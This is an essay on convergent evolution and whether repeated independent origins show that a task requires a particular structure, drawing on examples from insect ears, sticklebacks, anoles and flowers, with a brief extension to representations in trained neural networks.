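# Convergent evolution as evidence that a task forces a structure

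## Convergent evolution and the argument from repetition to necessity

Convergent evolution, or convergence, is the separate origin of similar traits in lineages (lines of descent from an ancestral population) whose common ancestor lacked the trait. For example, coffee, tea and cacao plants all make the same molecule, caffeine. Losos (2017), in *Improbable Destinies*, describes a phylogeny that researchers built by comparing the DNA of many plant species. A phylogeny is a tree of relationships that places species with a more recent common ancestor on nearer branches. Cacao is more closely related to maple and eucalyptus trees than to tea or coffee. Coffee shares a closer ancestor with potatoes and tomatoes, and tea is only distantly related to cacao and coffee. The common ancestor of all three lived so long ago, and has so many descendants without caffeine, that separate origins are much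 more likely than a single one.

Likeness can also be inherited from a common ancestor, which is called homology. The bones in a human arm match those in a bat's wing because both animals got them from an early mammal. Appearance alone does not distinguish homology from convergence. Until 2013 zoologists recognised one species of beaked sea snake, aggressive and very venomous, living from the Gulf of Arabia to Australia. Genetic comparisons then showed that the Australian snakes were most closely related to other Australian sea snakes, and the Asian ones to other Asian species, so two lineages had separately evolved the same beak, colouring and aggression.

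If unrelated lineages keep evolving the same structure for a task, perhaps few other structures would work. The strongest form of this claim, structural necessity, is that any system that does a given task well, under stated conditions, must have a given structure. If true, this would let a biologist predict the internal structure of an animal nobody has examined.

Biologists do not fully agree on what counts as convergence. Some use the term only for lineages that were already very different, and call it parallel evolution when the lineages started out similar. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, apply the term convergence to every independently derived similarity, because the boundary between the two is often unclear. More important for the inference, some definitions describe only a pattern of similarity, while others include a cause, such as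 a shared environment. According to *What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015), inconsistent definitions, measures and inferred causes compromise researchers' conclusions about limits on evolution. It is circular to define convergence as similarity due to a shared environment and then offer it as evidence that the environment produced the similarity, a problem that pattern-only definitions avoid.

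### Replaying the tape of life

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case against inevitability in *Wonderful Life* (1989). The book is about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation about 511 million years old, whose fossils include many animals that looked like nothing now alive. Gould could find no trait that would have let an observer at the time predict which animals would survive, and he concluded that survival had been something of a lottery. He then imagined rewinding the tape of life to that period and letting it run again. He expected a radically different outcome, and doubted that a million replays would produce anything like a human being. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes his concession that if every replay strongly resembled the original, then what happened "pretty much had to occur".

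The reply to Gould came from Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who had described many of the strange Burgess animals on which Gould relied. Later finds placed several of these animals near known groups (*Hallucigenia*, which he first reconstructed as a tube on spiny stilts, now seems to be a relative of the velvet worms), and Conway Morris came to see repetition as the main pattern in evolution. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that convergence is ubiquitous, from molecules to social systems, and that it leaves evolution with "surprisingly few choices". His examples include poisonous frogs in Madagascar and the American tropics, and a rotary swimming motor that evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another major group of single-celled organisms. McGhee, in *Convergent Evolution*, attributes the repetition to physics and geometry, which allow only a limited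 number of ways to solve a functional problem. Klimentidis (2012), in *On the Limits of Diversity*, a review of the book, notes that McGhee tabulates the lineages that have converged on each trait. On this view, each separate origin of a trait counts as a natural repeat of Gould's experiment.

Gould's position was less extreme than some of his critics made it out to be. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, point out that McGhee refutes the claim that evolution never repeats itself, which Gould almost certainly did not hold. Gould accepted that laws of nature broadly constrain the forms organisms take, and he would probably have conceded that fast swimmers anywhere will have streamlined bodies. But he denied that the details of body plans would recur.

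The two sides can accept the same experiment and disagree about its importance. Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from a single clone, under identical conditions since 1988. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The other eleven had not done so after 65,000. When the researchers revived frozen samples from 16 points in that population's past and let them evolve again, the ability returned only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, so an earlier mutation must have made it more likely. Blount and colleagues treat this as a clear case of an outcome that depended on history. Conway Morris accepts that the dependence is real but calls it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can use citrate and wild *E. coli*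 sometimes does so with genes carried on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between cells. Blount and colleagues are asking whether this particular population would evolve the ability again, while Conway Morris is asking whether bacteria somewhere would evolve it.

Much of the rest of the debate has consisted of competing lists of examples. A sceptic can answer the example of hopping mice, which evolved independently on three continents, with the platypus, the kangaroo or the elephant, each of which evolved once. Losos thinks more examples on either side will not settle anything. Recent work, such as *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, tends to look at when evolution repeats itself and whether anyone can predict it.

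### Convergence as a natural experiment

Nobody can rerun the history of animals, so the evidence has to come from natural experiments. In a natural experiment, the researcher looks for existing cases whose similarities and differences are close to those she would have set up herself. Ecologists do this when they compare how plants and animals recolonise islands after volcanic eruptions. For convergence, the lineages should share the task and as little else as possible. Anything else they share is a confounder because it could also explain their similarity.

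Blount and colleagues compare natural convergence to a type of laboratory study in which populations first acquire different histories and then face the same conditions. In the first such study to measure the effect of history, researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let these evolve for 1,000 generations on another sugar, maltose. The clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at first, but the differences shrank quickly. Fitness measures performance, however, and later studies of this type often found that genetic differences persisted despite similar fitness. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring equal structure from equal performance.

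Powell and Mariscal first use natural convergence to support a modest conclusion, that a trait is an adaptation. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, extinct marine reptiles, both evolved flippers in water, which strongly suggests that flippers do similar work in both. The stronger conclusion that Conway Morris and McGhee want requires three further premises. First, the design problem (a demand on an organism, such as moving quickly through water, with no designer implied) must be widespread in the history of life. Second, the problem must have few possible solutions. Third, natural selection must be able to reach those solutions whatever body plan and way of developing a lineage has inherited.

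A raw count of repetitions supports none of these premises. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and mimicry of ants more than 70 times in insects and spiders. But these traits solve problems that arise only where there are beetles or ants, which may themselves be accidents of life's history on Earth. Water-carrying vessels have evolved much less often, yet Powell and Mariscal expect them to recur far more widely, because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere.

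Counting how often one solution evolved also doesn't show how many other solutions exist. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both extract grubs from wood. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long bristly tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, flexible finger. A survey of beaks would miss the aye-aye's solution. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design*, a 2026 review for engineers who copy biological structures, makes the related point that when many lineages perform the same function, this establishes that the problem is real, but not that any particular solution will work elsewhere.

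A count of independent origins also leaves out how similar the starting points were. Close relatives build their bodies with much the same genes, so they may evolve the same structure because of what they inherited. Powell and Mariscal call one form of this Gouldian repetition. Twenty origins within one family can therefore be weaker evidence that a task forces a structure than two origins in distant branches of life.

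Some invented numbers may help. Suppose ten structures would do a job equally well, and selection can reach each of them equally easily. If five lineages take up the job independently, the chance that all five end up with the same structure is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{4} = \tfrac{1}{10{,}000},$$

since the first lineage may have any of the ten and each of the other four must match it. Five matches out of five would be good evidence that the choice was narrower than supposed. Now let the five lineages inherit a strong developmental bias towards one of the ten. They will nearly always match, although nine other structures would have served. Or keep the lineages independent and unbiased, but let a hundred of them take up the job. About ten will have any given structure by chance, and a biologist who collects only those ten will have a longer list than before and almost no evidence.

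### Often, best and only

Three claims are easily confused: that a structure often evolves, that it is the best solution, and that it is the only solution. A structure may evolve often only because it is easy to produce. If a small change in development produces it, many lineages will get it, including some that would have done better with a different structure.

Claiming that a recurring body shape is the best one requires measuring how well it performs. Over about 160 million years, ichthyosaurs changed from long, serpentine animals to stockier, fish-like ones resembling sharks and dolphins. Gutarra, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of body plan evolution on the hydrodynamic drag and energy requirements*, tested whether reduced drag could explain this change by simulating the flow of water around digital models of nine ichthyosaurs and a bottlenose dolphin. They found that body shape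 had no major effect on drag. The fish-like body may have been superior in some other way, perhaps in turning or in pursuit, but its recurrence alone does not show which.

Proving that a structure is best does not prove that it is necessary. Lineages can get stuck with an inferior arrangement, and if even one such arrangement meets the stated standard for doing the task well, the structure is not indispensable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished "forced moves", which have no workable alternative, from "good tricks", which are useful enough that many lineages evolve them. Prescott (2007) applied this distinction to nervous systems in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?* and concluded that jellyfish and their relatives have some good tricks for controlling behaviour but largely lack specialised mechanisms for choosing between actions. So such a mechanism is not a forced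 move for every animal that behaves, though it could still be one for animals with more complicated lives.

Only the claim that no other solution exists is a claim of structural necessity, and Gould and Conway Morris were arguing about something else. Conway Morris holds that something very like a human was inevitable, which is a claim about what will happen. Structural necessity is conditional: *if* a system does the task well, it has the structure. A necessary structure could be very rare because hardly any lineage takes up the task. A structure could also appear in every replay without being necessary, merely because it is the easiest of several to reach. An argument for necessity therefore depends mostly on the premise that few solutions exist, and that premise has to be strengthened from "few" to "one".

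People now make the same argument about artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, connected by numerical weights that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network does well on a set of examples. Each training run usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so runs with different seeds normally start from different weights. A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a brain or network responds to an input. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites findings of similar representations in networks trained on different datasets, for different objectives, and on images or text. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that brains and networks are alike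 despite arising by very different processes, so a shared constraint must be selecting the solution. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) borrow the biological term in *Convergent Evolution*. They found regularities with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the way many language models represent numbers. They also found the same periods in how often numbers occur in the training text itself, so shared data can confound the comparison between models, as common ancestry does in biology.

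Anyone who wants to argue from convergence to necessity therefore has a good deal to check:

1. Which structure is supposed to be necessary, for what task, at what level of detail (its specificity), and how common are the conditions under which it recurs (its scope)?
2. Are the cases independent, or do shared ancestry and shared development explain the likeness? Eyes are the classic test.
3. Is the likeness greater than chance would produce, both in bodies and in genes?
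4. Could other structures do the same job as well?
5. Can physics predict the structure without help from the cases it is meant to explain?
6. How many lineages faced the task and did not evolve the structure?
7. Do the brain circuits that track direction and position pass these checks, and do networks trained on similar tasks add anything?
8. How should researchers measure likeness between the representations of trained networks, and are separately trained networks independent cases at all?

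## Saying which structure is necessary, and at what level of detail

Whether a katydid, or bush cricket, has "the same" ear as a mammal depends on which features one compares. Katydids hear with their front legs. Their eardrums sit just below the knee joint, and the inner ear is less than a millimetre long. Yet Celiker, Woodrow and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanical network equivalence between the katydid and mammalian inner ears*, describe the same three steps in both ears: capturing sound, converting vibrations in air into vibrations in liquid, and sorting them by frequency.

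Mammals sort sound frequencies on the basilar membrane, a strip inside the coiled inner ear whose mass and stiffness change along its length. Sound sends a wave along the strip, and each frequency shakes one place most. Celiker and colleagues built a computer model from X-ray scans of a katydid's ear to find out which part sorts frequencies there. On the tapering wall beneath the sensory cells, vibrations from tones of 20, 40 and 80 kilohertz peaked 470, 336 and 130 micrometres from the far end. The wall still sorted frequencies after they deleted the sensory cells, though they had to make it about four times stiffer. When they kept the cells but gave the wall a uniform thickness and stiffness, every frequency peaked near the same end. So the wall seems to sort frequencies as the basilar membrane does, at least in a model whose stiffness values they had chosen to match recordings from real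 ears.

The two ears are less alike in other features. The comparison below also draws on *Bridging the Gap Between Mammal and Insect Ears* (Warren and Nowotny, 2021) and *Using Drosophila to study mechanisms of hereditary hearing loss*. Its last two rows are based largely on research in fruit flies.

| Feature | Insect | Mammal | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sort sound by frequency | Sort sound by frequency | Yes |
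| Mechanism | Wave along a graded surface | Wave along a graded surface | Yes |
| Anatomy | Straight organ in the leg, walled with cuticle | Coiled organ in the head, encased in bone | No |
| Receptor cell | Neuron with a single hair-like cilium | Cell with a bundle of hairs and no outgoing nerve fibre | No |
| Channel that turns movement into a signal | Probably from the TRP protein family | Probably from the TMC protein family | No |
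| A gene that directs ear development | *Atonal* | *Math1* | Yes: each can replace the other |

The likeness appears in the whole organ and in its genes, but not at the levels in between. Even among vertebrates, one part of an ear can be homologous and another convergent. According to *The natural history of sound localization in mammals*, all jawed vertebrates inherited hearing by hair cells, but eardrums evolved separately in frogs, mammals and reptiles.

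### Two kinds of level

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to describe any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

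Biologists usually use "levels" to mean a hierarchy that runs from organs through tissues and cells to proteins and genes. This is mostly a hierarchy of parts, in which a cell, for example, is part of an ear. Marr's levels are not related in this way, since an algorithm is not part of a task, so one can ask all three of his questions about a part of any size.

Some receptor cells have to boost faint sounds. When sound pulls such a cell's channels open, its hairs briefly become less stiff and swing further. The channels then close and pull the hairs back, and if they do so in time with the sound, the movement grows. Researchers first wrote down this "gating-spring" model for hair cells in a bullfrog's inner ear. Warren and Nowotny point out that it also fits measurements from the antennae that fruit flies and mosquitoes hear with. But the frog's hairs have a skeleton of actin, while the insect's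 cilium has one of microtubules and probably uses a different molecular motor, dynein. On Marr's scheme, the two cells share a task and something close to an algorithm but differ in implementation. The scheme also applies to artificial networks, which have no tissues or genes to compare.

### Specificity and scope

How much detail to include is a separate choice. Powell and Mariscal define the specificity of a convergence as the number of shared features at a given level of organisation. "Insulation" and "blubber" both describe an animal's covering at the same level of organisation, but "blubber" is more specific. "Thermoregulation" is vaguer than either, since an animal can control its temperature with many different structures or habits.

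Antifreeze proteins show how much the level of description matters. Type II antifreeze protein has a very specific structure that has evolved a handful of times. Proteins that bind to ice and prevent cells from freezing are far more widespread, occurring in animals, plants, fungi and bacteria, and have many different structures. A biologist who counts all antifreeze proteins together will find a lot of convergence, but almost none of it is evidence that surviving the cold requires the type II structure.

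Powell and Mariscal use "scope" to mean how common the conditions for a trait's recurrence are. The rarest of these conditions limits the scope. A spindle-shaped body requires life in a fluid and enough internal structure to hold the shape. The whole dolphin form, with its flippers and tail, also seems to require a vertebrate body plan, because it has appeared only among vertebrates. Squid are spindle-shaped too, but apart from their eyes they look little like dolphins or sharks.

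McGhee predicted that any large, fast swimmers in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa would "look very similar to a porpoise, an ichthyosaur, a swordfish, or a shark". Gould would probably have conceded that such animals would be streamlined into a spindle shape. For any closer resemblance, Powell and Mariscal reply, the evidence comes from animals that inherited much of the same body. Gould wrote that the question was one of "scale, or level of focus".

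A vague description recurs at least as often as a more detailed one that falls under it, since every case of blubber is also a case of insulation. For example, ears with eardrums have evolved independently in at least seven orders of insects, at 15 or more places on the body, according to *Phylogenomic analysis sheds light on the evolutionary pathways towards acoustic communication*. But katydids are the only arthropods whose ears also have a mammal-like sequence of outer, middle and inner ear, according to *Reconstruction of an extinct soundscape reveals ultrasonic communication in the Jurassic*. The longer list of cases supports only the claim about eardrums. Predicting the inner ear of an unexamined animal requires the more detailed claim, for which there are far fewer cases.

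This is why the level has to come first. Imagine comparing two unrelated organs on 20 independent features, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of matching by accident. The chance of at least one match is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

A researcher who looks at the organs first and then calls whichever feature matches the important one can nearly always report a convergence. If she had named the feature beforehand, the chance of an accidental match would have been one in ten.

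### Does convergence support a law about structure, or only about function?

Philosophers of mind have long disputed nearly the same question. Multiple realizability is the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single psychological kind, such as pain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, used it against the theory that every mental state is a brain state. That theory requires mammals, reptiles and octopuses in pain to share some physical-chemical state that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam accepted that evolution might conceivably arrive at the same brain state everywhere, since he believed that octopus and mammal eyes had evolved virtually identical structures (their retinas in fact differ). But he thought the theory very ambitious, because it would be refuted if even one mental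 state, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in two species. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to an organism's inputs, behaviour and other states.

If Putnam's view is right for a given trait, convergence supports a law about what organisms do, but doesn't show which structure they must have to do it. Antifreeze is a good example. Powell and Mariscal add that the more structures can perform a function, the more reliably the function will recur and the less reliably any particular structure will.

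The best argument on the other side comes from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, as summarised in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (Mallatt and Feinberg, 2021). If hundreds of structures could do a job, distant lineages should rarely end up with similar ones. They often do, so physics and history must limit the options to a few. Shapiro expects a "handful" of ways to realise a mental state. Mallatt and Feinberg compare this to drill bits for oil wells, of which only two types are practical.

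Shapiro takes convergence as evidence that few structures will work. *Functional Properties and Convergence in Biology* (2022) notes that other philosophers take it as evidence that different structures can perform the same function. Both readings can be right about the same pair of animals, since katydids and mammals share a graded surface but build it from different materials.

Settling such cases requires a rule for when two structures count as different solutions. Polger and Shapiro propose four conditions in *The Multiple Realization Book*. The two things must belong to the same kind under one scientific classification and to different kinds under another. The features that separate them must be among those that make them do the job, and the difference must be greater than the ordinary variation within a kind. Two corkscrews of different colours do not count as different solutions because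 colour does not help to pull a cork. Two with slightly different handle lengths do not count either, because although length matters, the difference is within ordinary variation.

The rule still leaves room for judgement, as the escape reflexes of squid and fish show. Both animals need a very fast signal along an axon, the long fibre of a nerve cell. Mallatt and Feinberg give the speed as

$$V \propto \frac{1}{C_m}\sqrt{\frac{d}{4R_mR_i}},$$

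where $d$ is the axon's diameter, $C_m$ and $R_m$ are the capacitance and resistance of its membrane, and $R_i$ is the resistance of the fluid inside. Squid have giant axons 1 to 1.5 millimetres wide. The fish's axon is only 0.04 to 0.09 millimetres wide, but it has a coat of myelin, a fatty sheath. Suppose, crudely, that the sheath acts like $n$ membranes stacked together. Then $C_m$ falls to $C_m/n$ and $R_m$ rises to $nR_m$, so the speed rises by a factor of $n/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$, exactly what the animal would gain by making the axon $n$ times wider.

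Mallatt and Feinberg count these as two solutions. Polger and Shapiro would probably count them as one, since they discuss a similar example, wires that reach the same electrical resistance with different lengths and thicknesses, and say that all the wires resist in the same way. Either choice creates a problem for claims of structural necessity. The claim that a fast escape signal requires a giant axon is false, because fish manage without one. The claim that it requires a favourable value of this formula may well be true, but an anatomist can learn very little from it about what she will find.

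Birds lack a neocortex, the six-layered sheet that covers a mammal's brain, yet they do much of what clever mammals do. Güntürkün (2011) infers in *The convergent evolution of neural substrates for cognition* that higher cognition does not require layering. That inference is sound if birds are doing the same task, because one exception refutes a claim of necessity. Polger and Shapiro (2017) reply in *Bird Brains* that layers are the wrong thing to compare. In the regions that process sound, birds and mammals have nerve cells of similar shape, connected in nearly the same way.

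Mallatt and Feinberg object that the basic circuit, which has three types of neuron, also exists in the lamprey, a jawless fish without the higher abilities of birds and mammals. This shows that the circuit is not sufficient for those abilities, but it could still be necessary. Their more relevant objection is that the connections differ between birds and mammals. In birds, one of the three types sends more feedback to the others, and in one region the input neurons connect directly to the striatum, an area that helps to choose movements. These differences rule out the claim that the mammalian version of the connections is necessary, but not the less specific claim that the basic circuit is necessary.

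Part of this dispute is about whether two structures must be homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor, to count as the same. Polger and Shapiro cite evidence that the bird and mammal structures are homologous, and Balari and Lorenzo propose homology as the general test of sameness. Anyone arguing from convergence has to reject that test, because under it two convergent structures could never be the same, and convergence could never support a law about structure. The comparison has to rest on form and workings, with ancestry as a separate question. More recent work has also weakened the case for homology. New England Skeptical Society (2025) quotes one of the researchers as saying that most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on through this part of the brain, "have evolved in new and different ways in each species". This makes birds and mammals better as independent cases,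 but also less similar, at least in their genes.

So coarse convergence can support a law about structure, as long as the coarse description still names a structure. "Spindle-shaped" does, because a fast swimmer could conceivably have another shape. "Some means of conserving heat" only restates the task, since any animal that conserves heat must have one. Making a claim of necessity vaguer can always rescue it from its exceptions, but past a certain point it becomes true by definition. Shapiro's argument also does not show that any one structure is necessary, because it leaves a handful of possibilities.

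### Stating the claim so that it can fail

A claim of structural necessity needs five parts. For the katydid's ear they might be:

1. Task: tell sounds apart by frequency.
2. Conditions: an animal on land, hearing sound that arrives through the air.
3. Structure: a surface whose mass and stiffness change along its length, so that different frequencies shake different places most.
4. Level: the mechanics of the organ, with its position, materials, cells and genes left open.
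5. A different solution: any ear that separates frequencies without such a surface.

Stated like this, the claim can be checked against other ears. A locust has no row of sensory cells like the katydid's, but Warren and Nowotny describe a travelling wave on its eardrum, where the thin part responds best to high frequencies and the thick part to low ones. At the claim's level of detail, this is the same solution as the katydid's. *Developmental constraint of insect audition* notes that some moths have a single sensory cell in each ear. These moths count against the claim only if they can tell frequencies apart.

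Turtles, frogs and chicks are harder to reconcile with the claim because their hair cells can tune themselves electrically. Charged atoms flow in and out of each cell at a particular frequency, and the cell responds most strongly to sound at that frequency. Birds also have a travelling wave, so they may not be clear exceptions, but a turtle that relied on electrical tuning alone would refute the claim. Electrical tuning stops working at about 1 kilohertz, so one could restrict the claim to higher frequencies. Anyone who adds that condition after learning about turtles should test it on animals they have not yet examined.

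## Separating the demands of the task from shared development

Testing a precise claim still requires independent cases, which close relatives may not provide. Many salamander species, for example, have separately gone from five toes to four. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, traces this to the way salamanders grow their feet. The number of toes depends partly on the number of cells in the limb bud, the swelling from which a limb grows. Smaller bodies and larger cells both reduce that number, so either change can lead to the loss of a toe, whether or not four toes suit the species' way of life better than five.

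All the species inherited the same link between cell number and toe number, which could explain their similarity by itself. The trait still counts as having separate origins under the usual test of independence, because the common ancestor had five toes. That test rules out inheritance of the finished trait, but not of the machinery that produces it.

Powell and Mariscal describe a minority view among biologists that two similar traits are independent only if the lineages inherited neither the trait nor the genes and developmental processes behind it from a common ancestor. Other biologists require only that the trait itself was not inherited, and use the word "parallelism" for convergence that arises through the same inherited genes or developmental pathways.

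Gouldian repetition is a narrower idea, because it requires both that selection acted on inherited machinery and that this machinery could easily have been different. Gould's example was the maxilliped, a feeding limb that crustaceans have repeatedly evolved from their front walking legs through the same inherited pathways. His view of history predicts such repetition, since a body plan that survived by luck will keep producing much the same variations.

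Requiring that the machinery could have been otherwise excludes some cases. The hammerhead ribozyme, a piece of RNA that cuts itself, has evolved many times, quite possibly because some RNA shapes arise from random sequences more easily than others. Powell and Mariscal, who ask what would recur in other histories of life, do not assume that its repeated evolution is Gouldian repetition, and such a bias would presumably exist wherever there is RNA. But the ribozyme is no better evidence of structural necessity than the salamander's toes, since it too may recur only because it arises easily.

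### Lizards on separate islands

*Anolis* lizards have evolved similar sets of species on different Caribbean islands. Species that live on twigs tend to have short legs, for instance, while those that live low on tree trunks tend to have long ones. Losos and his colleagues, and later the philosopher John Beatty, read this as a replicated experiment that contradicts Gould, because the islands are isolated but have similar habitats.

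Powell and Mariscal object that the lizards, though separated by sea, still shared their development, because every lineage started with nearly the same anole body and the same ways of altering it. Stone, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite some evidence for this in *Rapid floral syndrome convergence in Penstemon through independent genetic variation*, which is mainly about flowers. Some measurements of an anole's skeleton tend to vary together because the same genes affect them, and the island forms differ from one another in these same combinations of traits. So the forms may have evolved in the directions where inherited variation was most plentiful.

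I think the strength of this objection depends on which claim is being tested. Close relatives are ideal for finding out whether a habitat causes a change, because so little else differs between them. The islands are therefore good replicates for testing whether an anole living on twigs will evolve short legs, but poor ones for testing whether any climbing animal on twigs needs them, because the experiment included only anoles.

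### Sticklebacks without a pelvis

Biologists know more about the shared development of the threespine stickleback, a small fish. Marine sticklebacks have a bony pelvis with two spines. They separately colonised many lakes and streams at the end of the last ice age, and more than 100 freshwater populations have since reduced or lost the pelvis or spines, according to *(Non)Parallel developmental mechanisms in vertebrate appendage reduction and loss*. This is probably because of differences in predators and water chemistry. The stickleback appears to be one of the best-replicated natural experiments.

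Many of the losses trace to one stretch of DNA, a switch, or enhancer, that turns on the nearby gene *Pitx1* in the growing pelvis. Chan, Marks and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive evolution of pelvic reduction in sticklebacks by recurrent deletion*, found that different populations had lost the pelvis through deletions of this enhancer. *Pitx1* is involved in the development of limbs and the pituitary gland. Disabling the whole gene kills laboratory animals, but these deletions leave the gene's other functions intact. There are also signs that natural selection favoured the deletions.

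The enhancer breaks unusually easily. Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *DNA fragility in the parallel evolution of pelvic reduction in stickleback fish*, inserted it into artificial chromosomes in yeast. Chromosomes carrying the marine version broke about 25 to 50 times as often as those without the enhancer. Chromosomes carrying the version from fish with a reduced pelvis broke at about the normal rate, apparently because the deletions had already removed the fragile part. The fragility seems to come from long runs of alternating T and G in the DNA, which broke chromosomes even without the rest of the enhancer.

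Fragility matters because a small population may wait a very long time for a particular mutation. Xie and colleagues put the mutation rate at about $10^{-9}$ for a typical single-letter change and $10^{-5}$ for a fragile site. In a population of $N$ fish, each with two copies of the DNA, the expected number of mutations that arise and then spread over $T$ generations is roughly

$$2N\mu Tp,$$

where $\mu$ is the mutation rate and $p$ is the chance that a new mutation spreads. Take an invented lake with 10,000 fish, 10,000 generations and a $p$ of 0.02. The expected number is 0.004 for the single-letter change and 40 for the fragile site. The single-letter change would almost never arise and spread, even though selection favours both equally.

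Powell and Mariscal accept that sticklebacks would probably lose the pelvis again if history restarted at the last ice age. But they count this as Gouldian repetition, because it depends on the developmental system of one family of fish. The fragile enhancer strengthens their case because it gives a reason for the repetition that doesn't depend on how many ways a fish can live in a lake.

Even so, Losos warns against treating repeated use of a gene as proof that the animals had no better option. Losing the pelvis might be the best adaptation to living in a lake, and changing the enhancer might just be the quickest way to lose it. To show that development limited the outcome, biologists would need to check whether other variants ever occur in these or related populations, or try to produce them by selective breeding. If they can produce alternatives, they can measure whether any works better.

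### Testing for shared machinery

The easiest test of independence is how distantly related the lineages are, since more distant relatives usually develop more differently. Powell and Mariscal cite stinging hairs that break off in an attacker's skin, which both plants and animals have evolved.

But distant relatives can still use the same inherited genes. *Whole-genome Comparisons Identify Repeated Regulatory Changes Underlying Convergent Appendage Evolution* reports damage to the same *Pitx1* enhancer in other groups of fish that have reduced or lost their pelvic fins. The deletions differ in size and position, so they happened separately, but they all affected an enhancer that these fish had inherited. Biologists use the term deep homology when structures that arose separately share inherited genes or cell types.

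Different genes are better evidence of independence. Arctic cod and Antarctic notothenioid fish have nearly identical antifreeze proteins built from different genes, which Losos regards as strong evidence that selection can produce the same structure from different starting points. But different genes may still have a common origin. Two groups of frogs evolved identical skin toxins from different hormone genes, but if those genes began as copies of one older gene, they may have kept some of its structure.

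A more direct test is a knock-out experiment, in which researchers disable a gene and see what fails to develop. They can't do this with extinct lineages such as ichthyosaurs, and the results are hard to interpret when a gene has several functions. If an animal dies without *Pitx1*, for example, researchers learn little about the gene's role in the pelvis. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting only the enhancer in sticklebacks, which was enough to cause deletions and the loss of pelvic structures.

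Knock-outs can also make two traits look less independent than they are. Any two animals share many genes that their organs need to develop, but most of these genes do not explain why the organs are alike. Powell and Mariscal therefore recommend asking whether the shared gene shapes the similar feature itself. The *Pitx1* enhancer clearly meets this criterion, since deleting it causes the loss of the pelvis. *Pax6*, which helps start eye development in many animals, is more doubtful.

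This seems to me the best of the three tests, but we still have to decide whether "the same machinery" means the same mutation, the same gene or the same developmental pathway. As with the katydid's ear, the answer also depends on how broadly we describe the trait. The wings of birds, bats and pterosaurs are built differently, which suggests that they evolved independently. But all three are modified forelimbs, and as Losos points out, no vertebrate has wings in addition to forelimbs.

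### Red flowers for hummingbirds

Powell and Mariscal give flowers adapted to hummingbirds as an example of low independence, because they have evolved nearly 20 times but only among close relatives. Stone and colleagues examined one such group, *Penstemon*, a genus of about 290 North American wildflowers. Most species attract bees or wasps with fairly wide flowers in blue, purple or pale colours, but at least twenty lineages have switched to narrow red flowers with a lot of nectar, which suit hummingbirds.

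The researchers sequenced the genomes of 20 species from one branch of the genus. The four species pollinated by hummingbirds were each most closely related to bee-pollinated plants, so red flowers had evolved four times. The red flowers could still have had a common source if the hummingbird-pollinated species had interbred and passed on the genes for them. But tests of all six pairs of these species found no sign of this. Where two of them did share DNA variants, the shared stretches were too old to have come from recent interbreeding.

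The species also differ in how they became red. Three make a red pigment called pelargonidin, while the fourth makes cyanidin instead. So close relatives can evolve very similar flowers without acquiring the genes for them from one another, and through partly different chemistry.

That still falls short of full independence. The species may have drawn on variants already present in their common ancestor, or the same genes may have mutated separately in each. Separate mutation is plausible for colour, because new mutations that disable a single pigment gene have produced red flowers elsewhere in the genus. All penstemons also inherited a tubular flower and nectaries that refill during the day. Shifts to pollination by moths or wind are rare or unknown in the genus, and most of its species lack the strong scent that attracts moths. The inherited flower may make it easier to shift from bees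 to hummingbirds than to other pollinators.

### When likeness and adaptation come apart

Shared development can also mislead biologists about which trait selection favoured. Several salamander species have evolved webbed feet, which look like an adaptation for clinging to smooth, wet surfaces. Some of the species can cling this way, but Losos reports that many cannot. One possible explanation is that selection favoured a smaller body, which the salamanders evolved by keeping juvenile features, including webbed feet, into adulthood. Close relatives are especially likely to evolve the same side effects because they tend to inherit the same connections between traits.

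A useful trait may also be older than its present use. Lizards that live among rocks often have flat heads, which probably help them fit into crevices. *Anolis bartschi* lives among rocks and has a flat head, but it inherited that head from ancestors that lived in trees, so it is not another lineage that evolved a flat head for life among rocks. Random change can also make lineages more alike, so researchers need to estimate statistically how much similarity to expect by chance.

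Species can also adapt to the same task in different ways. Burrowing rodents have all adapted to digging, but some dig with their forelegs, some with their hind legs and some with their teeth. Losos suggests that such differences can arise from what each lineage started with, or from the order in which mutations happened to occur.

Chitons, molluscs with eight shell plates, may be an example of how starting points influence evolution. Their shells contain tiny sense organs, some probably sensitive to light, that do not provide vision by themselves. Varney, Speiser and colleagues (2024) combined DNA with fossil dates in *A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems* and found that chitons evolved visual systems four times in the last 260 million years. Two lineages have hundreds of shell eyes with lenses, and the other two have thousands of smaller, simpler eyespots.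 Both let the animal see where things are, and chitons of both types can live on the same rock.

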